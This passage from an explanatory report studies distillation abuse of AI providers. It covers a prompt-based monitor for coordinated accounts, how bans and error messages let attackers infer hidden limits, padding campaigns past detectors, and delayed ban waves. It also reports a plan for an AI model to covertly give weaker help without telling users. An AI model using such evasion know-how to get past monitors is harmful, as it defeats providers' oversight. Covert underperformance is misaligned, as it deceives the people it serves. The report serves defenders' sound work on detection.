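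The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that an April 23 White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection. In a joint advisory in September, quoted by CyberScoop, the NSA, CISA and the FBI went further and claimed that distillation forms "the core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. This lends some support to Anthropic's account, though the agencies may well have relied partly on the accusing companies' own data.

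It seems likely that Chinese laboratories used Claude through large numbers of false accounts. It is harder to judge the exact totals, or whether each account belonged to the named laboratory or to another customer of the same reseller.

### Sharing indicators between companies

When a campaign uses several providers, each one holds only part of the evidence. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu allegedly collected answers to computer-security challenges from another American laboratory's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. The other laboratory would have seen someone solving many security challenges, while Anthropic would have seen someone grading answers. Either activity could come from a legitimate security firm, and the pattern is much clearer when the two records are compared.

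Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. These are traces, such as network addresses or domain names, that another company can search for in its own logs. Some of the February attributions drew on partners who had seen the same actors on their platforms. For the dating-app network, Anthropic published a few domains and a network address, and gave more sensitive details directly to Apple and Google. The White House also plans to give American AI companies information about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

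Shared indicators can be wrong or out of date. A proxy address that a campaign used in May could belong to a hotel by August. If five companies copy the same mistaken entry, their agreement looks like five separate confirmations. A company receiving an indicator needs to know when the sender saw it and how the sender linked it to abuse. The company should also look for evidence in its own traffic before acting.

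### When only the prompts are left

A careful operator may use accounts that share no payment card, address or template. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), by an independent researcher, examines what a provider could still learn from the prompts. Its monitor checks once a week for a group of accounts whose prompts are more alike than those of any group of ordinary users in past weeks.

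The first step is to give each account a topic fingerprint. A language model turns every prompt into an embedding, and the monitor then measures the embeddings along a large number of random directions:

$$
\rho_a(\omega_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n_a} e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega_j\cdot\varphi(x_i)}
$$

Here φ(xᵢ) is the embedding of one of account a's nₐ prompts, and ωⱼ is one random direction. Each term in the sum is like an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on where the prompt lies along that direction. If an account sends 30 prompts on one subject, the arrows point roughly the same way and may add up to nearly 30, whereas 30 prompts on scattered subjects give arrows that mostly cancel, for a total of about 5 or 6. The list of totals, one for each direction, is the account's fingerprint.

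The monitor next compares the fingerprint with traffic from the preceding four weeks:

$$
y_a=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\frac{\rho_a-n_a\mu}{\sqrt{n_a}}
$$

μ and Σ are the average and spread of a single ordinary prompt's values in those weeks. Subtracting nₐμ removes the total expected from the same number of ordinary prompts, so an account doesn't stand out for asking about a popular subject. Dividing by the square root of nₐ keeps a busy account from standing out for its volume alone. The result, yₐ, describes how far and in which direction the account departs from normal traffic.

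The monitor then searches for accounts that depart from normal in the same direction. Its simplest version multiplies each account's departure by every other account's and looks for a block of large values. This has a flaw, because somebody who asks only about chemistry homework has such a large departure that they can dominate the result alone. Mixing ordinary prompts into an attacker's accounts also makes their departures smaller. Khilar's improved version, hollowed selection, ignores size and compares only direction:

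$$
R_{ab}=\frac{\tilde y_a\cdot\tilde y_b}{\lVert\tilde y_a\rVert\,\lVert\tilde y_b\rVert}\quad(a\neq b),\qquad R_{aa}=0
$$

The tilde means the monitor has subtracted the week's average departure, which removes shifts common to all accounts, such as questions about the same news event. Each entry is then 1 if two accounts depart in exactly the same direction and around 0 if their departures are unrelated. The monitor sets each account's comparison with itself to zero so that the chemistry student's account doesn't count as a group on its own.

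The monitor computes the table's leading eigenvector, which gives large weights to accounts that resemble one another as a group. It selects the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight. It then scores this group by comparing how tightly its prompts cluster at a broad scale, which reveals shared topics, and at a fine scale, which reveals near-copies. Groups that share a topic without sending near-identical text score highest.

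Khilar chose this score expecting it to recognise machine-written training data with the duplicates removed. But in the experiments, human-written prompts were easier to detect than generated ones (94% against 79%). The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, whatever its cause.

To set the alarm threshold, the monitor runs the same calculation on whole past weeks. It keeps the weeks whole because shuffling accounts from different weeks together would break up the legitimate groups that a detector has to tolerate. A threshold that Khilar set from early weeks and never updated gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks, instead of the intended 1%.

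### The benign-coordination barrier

Legitimate users can also resemble one another. Hundreds of students ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and one company's scripts may send the same template from several accounts. A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group will therefore always find one, even when every user is legitimate. Khilar calls this obstacle the benign-coordination barrier. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the barrier is the score that the highest-scoring legitimate group exceeds in only 1% of weeks. The monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign scores above that barrier.

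This limits how often any detector that relies on prompts can catch the campaign. Suppose a legitimate group behaves exactly like the campaign in 50 out of 1,000 weeks, and the provider tolerates ten false alarms over that period. Even if all ten fall in those 50 weeks, the detector fires in only 20% of them. A week with the real campaign looks the same, so the detector can catch it at most 20% of the time. In general, if the false-alarm rate is α and the matching legitimate group appears in a share π of weeks, the detection rate cannot exceed α/π.

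The height of the barrier varies. Khilar compared the strongest group pattern in real weeks with the pattern after shuffling. A ratio of 1 would mean that users are no more coordinated than chance would produce. The ratio was 1.14 in the weeks used to develop the monitor and 2.22 in later weeks, so a provider would have to keep measuring it on its own traffic.

### What the monitor caught

The data came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Khilar treated each disguised IP address as an account and replaced 50 legitimate accounts with attackers who together sent about 1,640 prompts a week. Each attacker sent about as many prompts as a typical user. In the development weeks, tests of individual accounts caught the campaigns at most 1% of the time.

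Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used to make any design choices. The table shows how often three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in windows of 64 to 252 accounts. Multi-outlier selection extends the hollowed version by scoring up to 20 candidate groups and keeping the highest score.

| Traffic added to the week | Simplest version | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
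|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign using a maths training dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with half the prompts ordinary | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to resemble real traffic most closely | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The undisguised campaign was easy to catch. Of these three methods, only hollowed selection worked against the padded campaign, in which half the prompts were ordinary. It detected 50% to 57% of padded campaigns in three repeats, 89% with a different embedding model, and 96% in larger windows that held a whole week's accounts. A simpler scan for surges of traffic on particular topics caught 37% in the first setting, but it caught only 9% with the other embedding model and gave false alarms in 11.3% of the larger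 windows.

The frozen test used only one maths dataset. In the development weeks, the simplest version caught 93% of campaigns drawn from that dataset, 62% of those using programming tasks and 1% of those using a broad mixture of instructions. A distiller who wants general ability rather than a single skill could therefore be much harder to find than readers would expect from the headline figures.

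Before choosing a model, a company may send it every question in a standard benchmark, perhaps from several accounts to save time. When Khilar simulated this with GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, the monitor generally flagged the honest test as readily as distillation. A reviewer could recognise questions from a public benchmark, but a company's private test would be harder to identify, especially if the provider had not kept the text.

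Khilar also ran the MMD window test by Liu, Guo and Dong on the development weeks. It caught 60% of the maths campaigns but raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, when its threshold should have allowed 1%. The low false positive rate in Liu, Guo and Dong's experiments therefore did not hold for traffic that changes from week to week.

### From the experiment to a real provider

Attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window of Khilar's frozen test, which is unrealistically high. A campaign of 3,500 accounts, the size of Alibaba's at its peak, would reach 14% only if the provider had 25,000 or fewer active accounts. In the development weeks, Khilar tried attacker shares of 2.5% and below and found no detector with both a usable false-alarm rate and a reasonable chance of catching the campaign.

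Part of the difficulty at this scale was finding the right accounts. The attackers' true group still scored above the threshold, but the simplest version no longer selected it. Multi-outlier selection found 93–100% of undisguised campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts when Khilar set its threshold with knowledge of the weeks under test. With a threshold that a provider could have set in advance, false alarms rose to 5%.

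Dividing customers into small windows doesn't solve the problem. A provider with 100,000 accounts would need about 400 windows of the size in the table, and a false-alarm rate of 1.9% would give it seven or eight false alarms a week. Dividing accounts at random would also leave the attackers' share of each window unchanged. Examining only new accounts, or only those on a suspicious network, might help because abusers should be more common among them, but the experiments don't establish how well that would work.

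When the monitor learned its thresholds from past weeks that already contained campaign traffic, detection of hollowed selection fell from 98% to 32%, and detection of multi-outlier selection fell from 89% to zero. Khilar recommends keeping an older, frozen copy of the history and watching for thresholds that drift.

WildChat is also consumer chat, whereas most distillation goes through an API, where traffic from legitimate software is far more repetitive. Several people may share one IP address. Khilar built the attackers' accounts by drawing prompts from a common pool, which may have made some of these accounts easier or harder to detect than real attackers' accounts. However, Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed. This makes it less likely that the paper presents only the experiments that worked, although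 no one independent has confirmed when Khilar recorded the predictions.

Moonshot's relay would be an even harder case. If an account forwards real customers' questions, its prompts may be statistically identical to honest users' prompts, and the ceiling on detection then applies in full. A relay that puts many people's sessions through one account might still show odd jumps between subjects, but this is a guess because Khilar did not simulate relays. Anthropic says it looks for proxy accounts through metadata and irregular activity, which may be the only evidence available.

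Prompts are more useful when a provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. In the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts in the groups that the simplest version flagged were attackers, but those groups contained only 12–31% of all attackers. Khilar also tested a case in which payment or network data had already exposed 30% of a campaign's accounts. Looking for other accounts that departed from normal in the same direction then recovered 96–100% of the whole campaign. This test assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for and had an ideal threshold, so a real investigation would do worse. The result still suggests that investigators can start with a few accounts that share a card or address, then use the prompts to find the rest.

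## How a block reveals the detection rule

A provider that finds an abusive account will usually want to close it. But the account's operator will notice, and can open another and use it a little differently. If the new account survives, the operator has learned something about why the old one was closed. A provider that enforces its rules quickly and consistently therefore risks becoming what security researchers call an oracle, which is anything that reveals a hidden rule by answering an attacker's repeated tests.

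### What an attacker can observe

A refusal or a ban is the most obvious clue to the detection rule. The attacker can also read the wording of an error message, note how long a ban took to arrive, and compare the accounts the provider closed with those it left open. Some providers send a notice with reasons. Subtler clues may include worse answers, withdrawn credit or a declined payment.

The table lists these clues roughly in order of how much an attacker could learn from each, starting with the most revealing. The order would change with circumstances, especially how carefully the attacker has set up the test.

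| What the attacker sees | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| A notice that names the reason | Which rule the account broke, with no testing needed |
| A detailed error message | Which check stopped the request, and sometimes the limit itself |
| An immediate refusal of one request | A yes or no about text that the attacker can change and resend |
| Which accounts survived a round of bans | One answer per account, useful if the accounts differed in known ways |
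| A prompt ban | Something in the account's record, probably something recent, gave it away |
| A ban that comes much later | Something in a long record gave it away |
| A change in billing or credit | Possibly a payment check, possibly an ordinary billing decision |
| Worse answers | Often very little, because quality varies from one answer to the next anyway |

Research on copying models supports ranking detailed answers among the most revealing. The most successful attacks in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) relied on services that returned a precise confidence value with each classification, as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML did at the time. A confidence value can show how far an input is from the decision threshold, whereas a yes or no shows only which side it is on.

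A provider may still have a good reason to give details. When Anthropic tightened its checks on outside software that posed as its coding tool, Claude Code, its automatic filters banned some users by mistake. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reported that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, publicly explained what had changed. Banned users needed that explanation, but anyone still running such software could also read it.

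When an operator has set up accounts in different ways, the ones that survive a ban can help reveal what triggered it. After Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, the second still worked. The operator could have concluded that Anthropic had not yet connected the two pools, and then looked for differences between them. This is a guess, but the comparison would have been obvious.

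### Finding a hidden limit in ten tests

Suppose a provider bans any account as soon as it reaches a certain number of requests in an hour. The limit is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. An attacker knows the rule and the range but not the limit, and tests one account at a time, learning immediately whether each is banned.

The first account sends 512 requests. If the provider bans it, the limit is 512 or lower, and if the account survives, the limit is 513 or higher. Either way, 512 possibilities remain. The next test splits those in half, leaving 256, and so on down to one. The attacker therefore needs ten tests, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1:

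$$
\log_2 1024 = 10
$$

On average, five of the ten accounts end in a ban. Trying every number in turn could take more than 1,000 tests. A wider range hardly helps the provider, because each doubling adds only one test. A range of about a million values takes 20. If the error message stated the limit, one test would be enough.

Adding more limits helps less than the number of combinations suggests. Five separate limits with 1,024 possible values each have more than a quadrillion combinations, but an attacker needs only 50 tests if they know what each limit measures and can vary one feature at a time while keeping the others safely low. The provider is better protected if the attacker doesn't know which features matter, or if the features add up to a single score, so that more of one can make up for less of another.

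### When the attacker knows the whole rule

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied the worst case for the defender, in which the attacker already knows the rule. It treated spam filtering as a game. The defender gains when the filter labels messages correctly and loses most when it blocks legitimate mail. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses some of that gain with every change to it, because a message altered too much no longer sells anything. The spammer looks for the changes that get a message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them if that loss is less than the message is worth.

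Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With the lightest penalty they tried for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. A second filter, designed to account for those changes, missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the second filter missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408.

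The experiment suggests that an exposed rule can become useless, and that a defender that predicts how attackers will respond can recover much of what it lost. But the second filter relied on the strong assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer always made the best available move against the original filter. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that if the spammer changes nothing, the second filter misclassifies some messages that the original would have classified correctly. An AI provider has only a rough idea of what it costs a distiller to change its prompts or rent different network addresses.

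### Learning a rule through tests

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the rule. They asked instead how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter flags. Most of their results concern filters that add up weighted features:

$$
\text{flag if}\ \sum_i w_i x_i > T,\qquad a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i-x_i^{*}\rvert
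$$

Each xᵢ is a feature of the message, such as whether it contains a particular word. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ and flags the message if the total exceeds the threshold T. A provider could score accounts the same way, using features such as daily volume or account age.

The second formula gives the attacker's cost, where x* is the message the attacker would ideally send and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker wants the lowest-cost version that the filter doesn't flag. Finding it is often easier than reconstructing the whole rule, because much of the rule may not affect that version. Similarly, a distiller doesn't need to understand a provider's entire detection system if it can find one profitable way of working that avoids detection.

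Lowd and Meek proved that when features can take any numerical value, an attacker can get as close as they like to the unflagged version that requires the least change. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features. Yes-or-no features are harder. Even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Yet if every change counts equally, the attacker can still efficiently find an unflagged version that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

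Some rules resist this kind of testing. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that flags every possible message except two. An attacker who knows one exception could find the other only by luck or an enormous search. An AI provider could not use such a rule because it would ban almost every customer.

The proofs assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses and can set them at will. They also assume that the attacker starts with one flagged and one unflagged example and receives a correct answer to every test. Lowd and Meek relaxed the first assumption when they tried the approach on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could change only words from a limited list. The table shows the median number of tests the attacker needed.

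| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |

More than half the attacks found a version within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and the worst result was 50% above it. These figures exclude attacks that failed at the start because the attacker couldn't find any feature that changed the verdict. This happened in 16.3% of attempts against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% against the other. The attack was not designed to use few tests, and Lowd and Meek expect that someone who knows the field could need far fewer.

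### Unreliable answers and changing rules

The ten-test search depends on every answer being right. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time, and a single error can leave the search permanently in the wrong half. The attacker can repeat each test three times and use the majority answer, which raises the chance of success to about 75% but requires 30 tests. Repeating each test five times raises it to about 92% and requires 50 tests.

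This fits Barreno and colleagues' argument that when a detector's verdicts are randomised, the information is still available in principle and the attacker only has to work harder to get it. They expect the method to suit few situations. An AI provider also can't ban innocent customers at random to confuse attackers. It could leave some detected accounts open, so that an account staying open would prove little, but a ban would still be good evidence that the account had broken the rule.

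Changing the rule may work better if the provider changes it faster than an attacker can learn it. Suppose the provider picks a new limit every Monday. An attacker who sees each test result immediately can finish ten tests that morning and use what they learned for the rest of the week. If each result takes a day, the provider will have changed the limit before the tenth arrives, although an attacker can shorten the delay by running several tests in parallel.

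The provider can't pick a limit at random, because it has to separate abuse from honest use. This week's limit will probably be close to last week's, so the attacker can start searching there. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing a filter today would help an attacker tomorrow, and what happens when the filter's answers are noisy.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated several rounds in which a spammer and a spam filter kept adapting to each other. When the spammer could add words, the two never reached a stable outcome. Adding words typical of legitimate mail helped the spammer until the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then stopped using them, the filter went back to associating them with legitimate mail, and they became useful to the spammer again. The same could happen with an AI provider's signals, so an exposed signal may be worth checking again after attackers stop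 avoiding it.

### Why a ban reveals less than a refusal

In the ten-test example, a ban is as informative as a refusal, because each is a single yes or no. Outside the example, a ban is usually much harder to interpret. After a refusal, the attacker can alter that one request slightly, send it again from the same account, and get another answer in seconds. A ban can follow from anything the account has done. If it sent 20,000 requests over three weeks from a shared address, and its owner paid with a virtual card, any of those facts might have contributed. The provider may also have banned it because of what another account did.

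To repeat the experiment, the attacker needs a new account. That account will probably have a different card, address and age, so if it isn't blocked, the attacker can't be sure which difference mattered. Reusing the old account's details would make a cleaner test, but the provider could then recognise the new account.

Each ban also uses up an account. Lowd and Meek's shortest median attack took about 9,000 tests and the longest about 261,000. If one test in ten had ended in a ban, the attacker would have lost 900 accounts in the first case and about 26,000 in the second, more than the largest proxy network Anthropic described was running at once. The attacks targeted spam filters, so these numbers give only a rough idea of scale. Replacement accounts may also be cheap for an operator who already has thousands.

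An operator who runs 20,000 accounts sees many bans and could compare them to find a pattern that no single ban would reveal. The provider can limit this by disclosing little when it acts, for example by returning a vague error message. Barreno and colleagues describe how operators of spam filters stop sending bounce messages and stop loading remote images, either of which could help a spammer learn what happened to a message. They also suggest giving attackers false feedback, but acknowledge that nobody can eliminate every source of real feedback. A customer will always find out, for example, that a banned account no longer works.

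Researchers have shown that attackers can exploit the feedback they get from rejected requests. Providers still block individual requests because a later ban cannot undo the harm from an answer already given. For example, keeping a filter secret would not have justified answering the request to help alter the chikungunya virus. The case for immediate blocking is weaker with distillation, because one more answer adds almost nothing to a collection of 151 million.

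Filters for dangerous content also lose less of their effectiveness than request limits do when attackers understand them. Someone who knows that a filter looks for help with altering viruses can disguise the request, but a heavy disguise may make the answer less useful, just as too many changes spoil a spammer's sales pitch. A distiller who knows that the limit is 1,000 requests an hour can send 999 without making the answers less useful.

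### A signal that outsiders found in the software

Attackers can also discover a detection rule without losing any accounts. On June 30, 2026, two people independently published the finding that Claude Code hides markers in its requests. One was the Reddit user LegitMichel777, who was searching the program for a way to restore a disabled feature, according to Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026). The other was a developer who was inspecting the program out of concern for privacy. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) is the developer's first-hand account.

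Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but a user can direct them to another server, as a reseller's customers do. When a user did this, the program checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and compared the server's name with a stored list that included Chinese companies, AI laboratories and known resellers. It recorded the results by slightly changing the punctuation of a sentence that gives the model today's date. The sentence still looked normal to the user. Hiding information in this way is called steganography. Thereallo inferred that Anthropic read the marks on its servers to find resellers and distillers.

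The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) traced the check to a version Anthropic released on April 2 without mentioning the check in the release notes. It quoted a post in which Shihipar called the check "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures, had been meaning to remove the check for a while, and would do so in the next day's release. SoylentNews carried a report that the team merged the removal on July 1 and that Anthropic had issued no formal statement beyond the engineer's post.

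Delayed bans could not have protected this signal, because the code that produced it was on customers' own computers. Anthropic had encoded the list so that a simple text search would not find it, but two users found it anyway. Outsiders can't inspect a check that runs on the provider's servers, so they have to infer it from what happens to their accounts. Delayed enforcement is useful mainly for signals checked on the server.

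Thereallo also argues that the check was easy to get around, so it mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups, such as a company's internal gateway or a research project. That is probably true of any use of the check after June 30. Before then, an attacker had to know about the check to avoid it, and most of a reseller's customers would have had no reason to look for it. The check may have identified many resellers in those three months. Shihipar's post, as The Decoder quoted it, gives no figures, so it is hard to say whether the information was worth the loss of trust.

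### Should detection depend on secrecy?

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Barreno and colleagues similarly assume that someone attacking a machine-learning detector knows how it learns, and often something about its training data, because they consider it safer to overestimate attackers than to underestimate them.

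Kerckhoffs's principle allows one secret, the key, which the owner can easily replace if it leaks. A detection threshold is also easy to replace, but it is much easier to discover than a key. An attacker guessing a key learns only whether each guess is right, so finding one key among 1,024 would take about 500 attempts on average. With a threshold, the attacker also learns whether to guess higher or lower, so ten tests are enough to find it among the same number of values.

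A provider can make its replaceable secrets more like keys by choosing them at random. Barreno and colleagues describe Anagram, a network intrusion detector that tests randomly chosen parts of each packet. Attackers who know how Anagram works but not which parts it will choose have to make every part look normal. An AI provider could likewise vary which signals it examines closely on each account. The provider would miss some abuse that a full check would catch, but attackers would have to hide every signal all the time.

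Other secrets are hard to replace. Investigators may need months to build a collection of confirmed abusive accounts, and attackers who learn what is in it can work out what the detector has learned to recognise. A small peculiarity in one operator's software may be all that connects thousands of accounts. An operator who learns of it can remove it in an afternoon, and the provider may have no other way to link the accounts. An immediate ban harms detection most when it would expose a signal like this.

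Some signals, such as Alibaba's requests for Claude's reasoning, need little secrecy because the abuse depends on them. Barreno and colleagues advise building detectors on features of the intrusion itself rather than on features that happen to accompany it. Such signals are the closest abuse detection comes to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle, but they are unlikely to be enough on their own because honest customers can produce them too.

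Attackers who learn a detection rule can also use it against honest customers. Barreno and colleagues note that some attackers want a detector to make mistakes, such as a merchant who wants a filter to block a competitor's customers. Someone who had stolen a company's API key and knew what triggers a ban could try to get that company banned. Keeping the rule secret gives honest customers some protection from this.

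Customers can also break a hidden rule by accident, and if the provider bans them, they have little basis for contesting the ban, though the law in some places may entitle them to reasons. Willison (2026) describes the outcry over another hidden measure, Anthropic's plan for Claude Fable 5 to detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and give less effective help without notifying the user. The policy was in a published document, but users could not have known when it applied to them. Anthropic responded to the outcry by making the safeguard visible, and told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

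Thereallo suggests that Claude Code could have reported the use of an outside server openly, in a documented field. That would have addressed the complaint about trust, but a reseller could have read the documentation and removed the field. A provider can be open about its general policy with much less risk of helping resellers avoid detection. It can tell customers that it looks for resellers and what data it collects from their computers, without revealing which combinations of signals lead to a ban.

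## Delayed and batched bans, and the evidence for them

A provider that wants to keep its detection rules secret can delay its bans. Delayed enforcement means acting against an account some time after detecting it. Batched enforcement means acting against many detected accounts at once, which online gamers call a ban wave. The two often go together, but not always. A provider could close each account a week after detecting it, which is a delay without a wave. It could also discover 5,000 linked accounts and close them all the same day, which would look like a wave from outside but involve no deliberate delay.

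### From the first flag to the ban

Suppose a detector flags an account because its prompts use a rare template to get the model to write out its reasoning. A provider that enforces immediately would close the account within minutes, while one that delays enforcement would record the flag and leave the account working. The record has to include the date, the signals and the requests behind them, because the provider may have deleted the conversations before anyone reviews the case.

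Delaying a ban achieves very little if the operator can notice the flag. When flagged accounts start to get slower answers, lose their free credit or face an identity check, the operator can tell from those changes that the accounts were detected, without waiting for the ban.

The provider keeps watching the account during the delay. An operator who believes the account is safe will probably keep using it in the same way, and may open others with the same card, software or template. Investigators can use these links to map the network, and may find within days that an account that seemed to be acting alone is one of 300. The delay can also help honest customers. If the flagged account belongs to a company testing the model on a benchmark, another week of traffic may make that clear.

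Before the provider acts, a reviewer checks the group and removes from it any accounts that were included by coincidence. The provider then closes the rest as nearly at once as it can. If closing 300 accounts took three days, the operator could change the details of the remaining accounts after losing the first few, and could also learn from the order of the closures. Accounts on a cloud platform are harder to coordinate because the cloud company may have to close them, and it needs to know the date in advance.

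### What different delays hide

An operator who knows the length of a fixed delay can trace a ban back to the day of detection. Suppose an account raises its traffic from 400 to 900 requests an hour on March 3, and the provider bans it on March 10. If the operator knows that bans always come seven days after detection, they will look at what the account did on March 3. They can learn the delay by breaking an obvious rule with a throwaway account and counting the days until the ban. After that, a fixed delay only slows the operator down, though this may still be worthwhile. Ten tests run one after another would take 70 days instead of a morning.

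With a random delay of between one and 14 days, the operator has to consider two weeks of activity as the possible cause of a ban. An account that is still open after five days may have passed the test or may be waiting for its ban, and the operator has to wait the full 14 days to be sure. But random delays work poorly against an operator with many accounts. If 50 accounts break the rule on the same day and the provider draws a separate delay for each, there is a 98% chance that at least one ban arrives on the first possible day, so the operator can infer the date of the violation from the earliest ban. A provider can prevent this by drawing one delay for the whole group.

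In a wave, the provider closes all the accounts it has detected since the previous wave, so the date of a ban shows only that detection happened before some cut-off. A wave can also combine accounts caught for payment fraud, reselling and distillation, which makes it harder for an operator to find a common cause. The operator can still compare the accounts that closed with those that stayed open. If waves come at regular intervals, the operator can also open new accounts the day after one wave and expect to use them until the next.

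A provider can make surviving accounts less informative by leaving some detected accounts open. If it spares one detected account in five at random, an operator who tests a detected setup on one account has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. Testing the setup on three accounts cuts that chance to 0.8%, so the operator can largely undo the effect with more accounts. Sparing all the accounts that share a setup works better, because testing that setup on more accounts then doesn't help.

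Accounts left active may also lead investigators to an operator's next network, but the provider is then knowingly serving an abuser. That would be very hard to defend if someone later used one of the accounts to help break into a hospital's computers.

### Testing many accounts between waves

Banning accounts in waves can slow an attacker's search for a hidden limit. In the earlier example, an attacker who tested one account at a time needed ten tests to find a limit between 1 and 1,024 requests an hour. If the provider bans accounts only once every four weeks, those tests take 40 weeks.

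The attacker can find the limit in fewer waves by running several accounts at once, each at a different rate. Three accounts might send 256, 512 and 768 requests an hour. If the next wave bans only the fastest, the limit is between 513 and 768. If it bans all three, the limit is 256 or lower. The wave has four possible outcomes (no bans, one, two or three), so it cuts the range to a quarter, compared with half when the attacker runs one account.

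In general, k accounts have k + 1 possible outcomes, because the provider never bans a slower account while leaving a faster one open. The number of values that an attacker can tell apart after r waves is therefore:

$$
N=(k+1)^r
$$

With 31 accounts, the attacker can find the limit among 1,024 possible values in two ban waves, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. The accounts first send 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 992 requests an hour. If the first wave removes every account from 416 upwards, the limit is between 385 and 416. The attacker then runs 31 accounts at 385 to 415 requests an hour and learns the exact limit from the second wave.

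| Test accounts per wave | Waves needed | Time, with a wave every four weeks | Accounts banned on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 weeks | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 weeks | 7.5 |
| 31 | 2 | 8 weeks | 31 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 4 weeks | about 512 |

The attacker can therefore save time by using more accounts. Moving from one test account to 31 saves 32 weeks but gets an average of 26 more accounts banned. That loss would be negligible for a proxy network that runs 20,000 accounts, but much more expensive for an attacker who needs a real person's identity document for each account. Delay works best when accounts are expensive to get, so a provider that tightens its sign-up checks also makes its ban waves more effective.

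The formula assumes that the provider judges each test account separately. If the provider has linked all 31 and closes the whole group when any one of them reaches the limit, the attacker sees only that all the accounts closed or that none did. The 31 accounts then reveal no more than one would, and the search again takes ten waves. To avoid this, the attacker has to give each test account its own card, address and software, which raises the cost of the test. This may be the best reason to map a network before banning it. The delay slows each round of tests, and the links between accounts let the provider prevent the attacker from running many tests in the same round.

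### An experiment on Instagram

The most direct evidence on hidden enforcement comes from social media. In *Following Their Footsteps*, DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) studied services that sell popularity on Instagram. The researchers were from the University of California, San Diego, and Facebook, which owns Instagram, so they could change how the site responded to real abusers.

Customers of these services hand over their Instagram passwords. Some services then use a customer's account to follow strangers and like their posts, hoping the strangers will do the same in return. Others make their customers follow one another and like one another's posts. The experiment covered three services that target strangers, Boostgram and the related services Instalex and Instazood, and one that trades actions among its customers, Hublaagram. Hublaagram alone had more than a million customer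 accounts over 90 days in late 2017, and DeKoven and colleagues estimated its revenue at over $800,000 a month, so it had good reason to notice interference.

The researchers signed up more than 150 decoy accounts to learn what each service's traffic looked like. They then set a daily limit on actions per account for each network the services used. If ordinary people also used the network, they set the limit so that 99% of those people's accounts stayed below it. They fixed the limits at the start of each phase so that the services couldn't shift them by changing their behaviour.

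Instagram either blocked actions above the limit or used delayed removal. A block made the action fail at once, which the service could see. With delayed removal, a follow went through and Instagram undid it one day later. DeKoven and colleagues could not delay the removal of likes, so they compared the two responses only for follows.

In the first, six-week phase, the researchers divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. One group received blocks, another received delayed removal, and a third served as a control. When follows were blocked, Boostgram immediately cut the number below the limit and then kept probing, much as in the hidden-limit example. The other services behaved similarly. The pattern looked automated, and the researchers found public code for one of the services that included a way to detect blocks.

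None of the services reacted to delayed removal, even though Instagram removed every follow above the limit. Only Hublaagram responded to the blocks on likes, and it took about three weeks, perhaps because it first had to build a way to detect them.

Since each response had affected only a tenth of accounts, the services might not have noticed the removals. DeKoven and colleagues therefore ran a second phase covering 90% of accounts, with about a week of delayed removals followed by about a week of blocks. Boostgram again did not react to the removals, but it cut its follows back to the limit once the blocks began.

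The researchers left the blocks on likes and the delayed removal of follows running for several more months. All the services eventually moved their likes to other networks, and one used an extensive set of proxies, so the blocks no longer affected this traffic. Instalex and Instazood eventually moved their follows back to the network where Instagram was still removing them, so they probably did not know about the removals.

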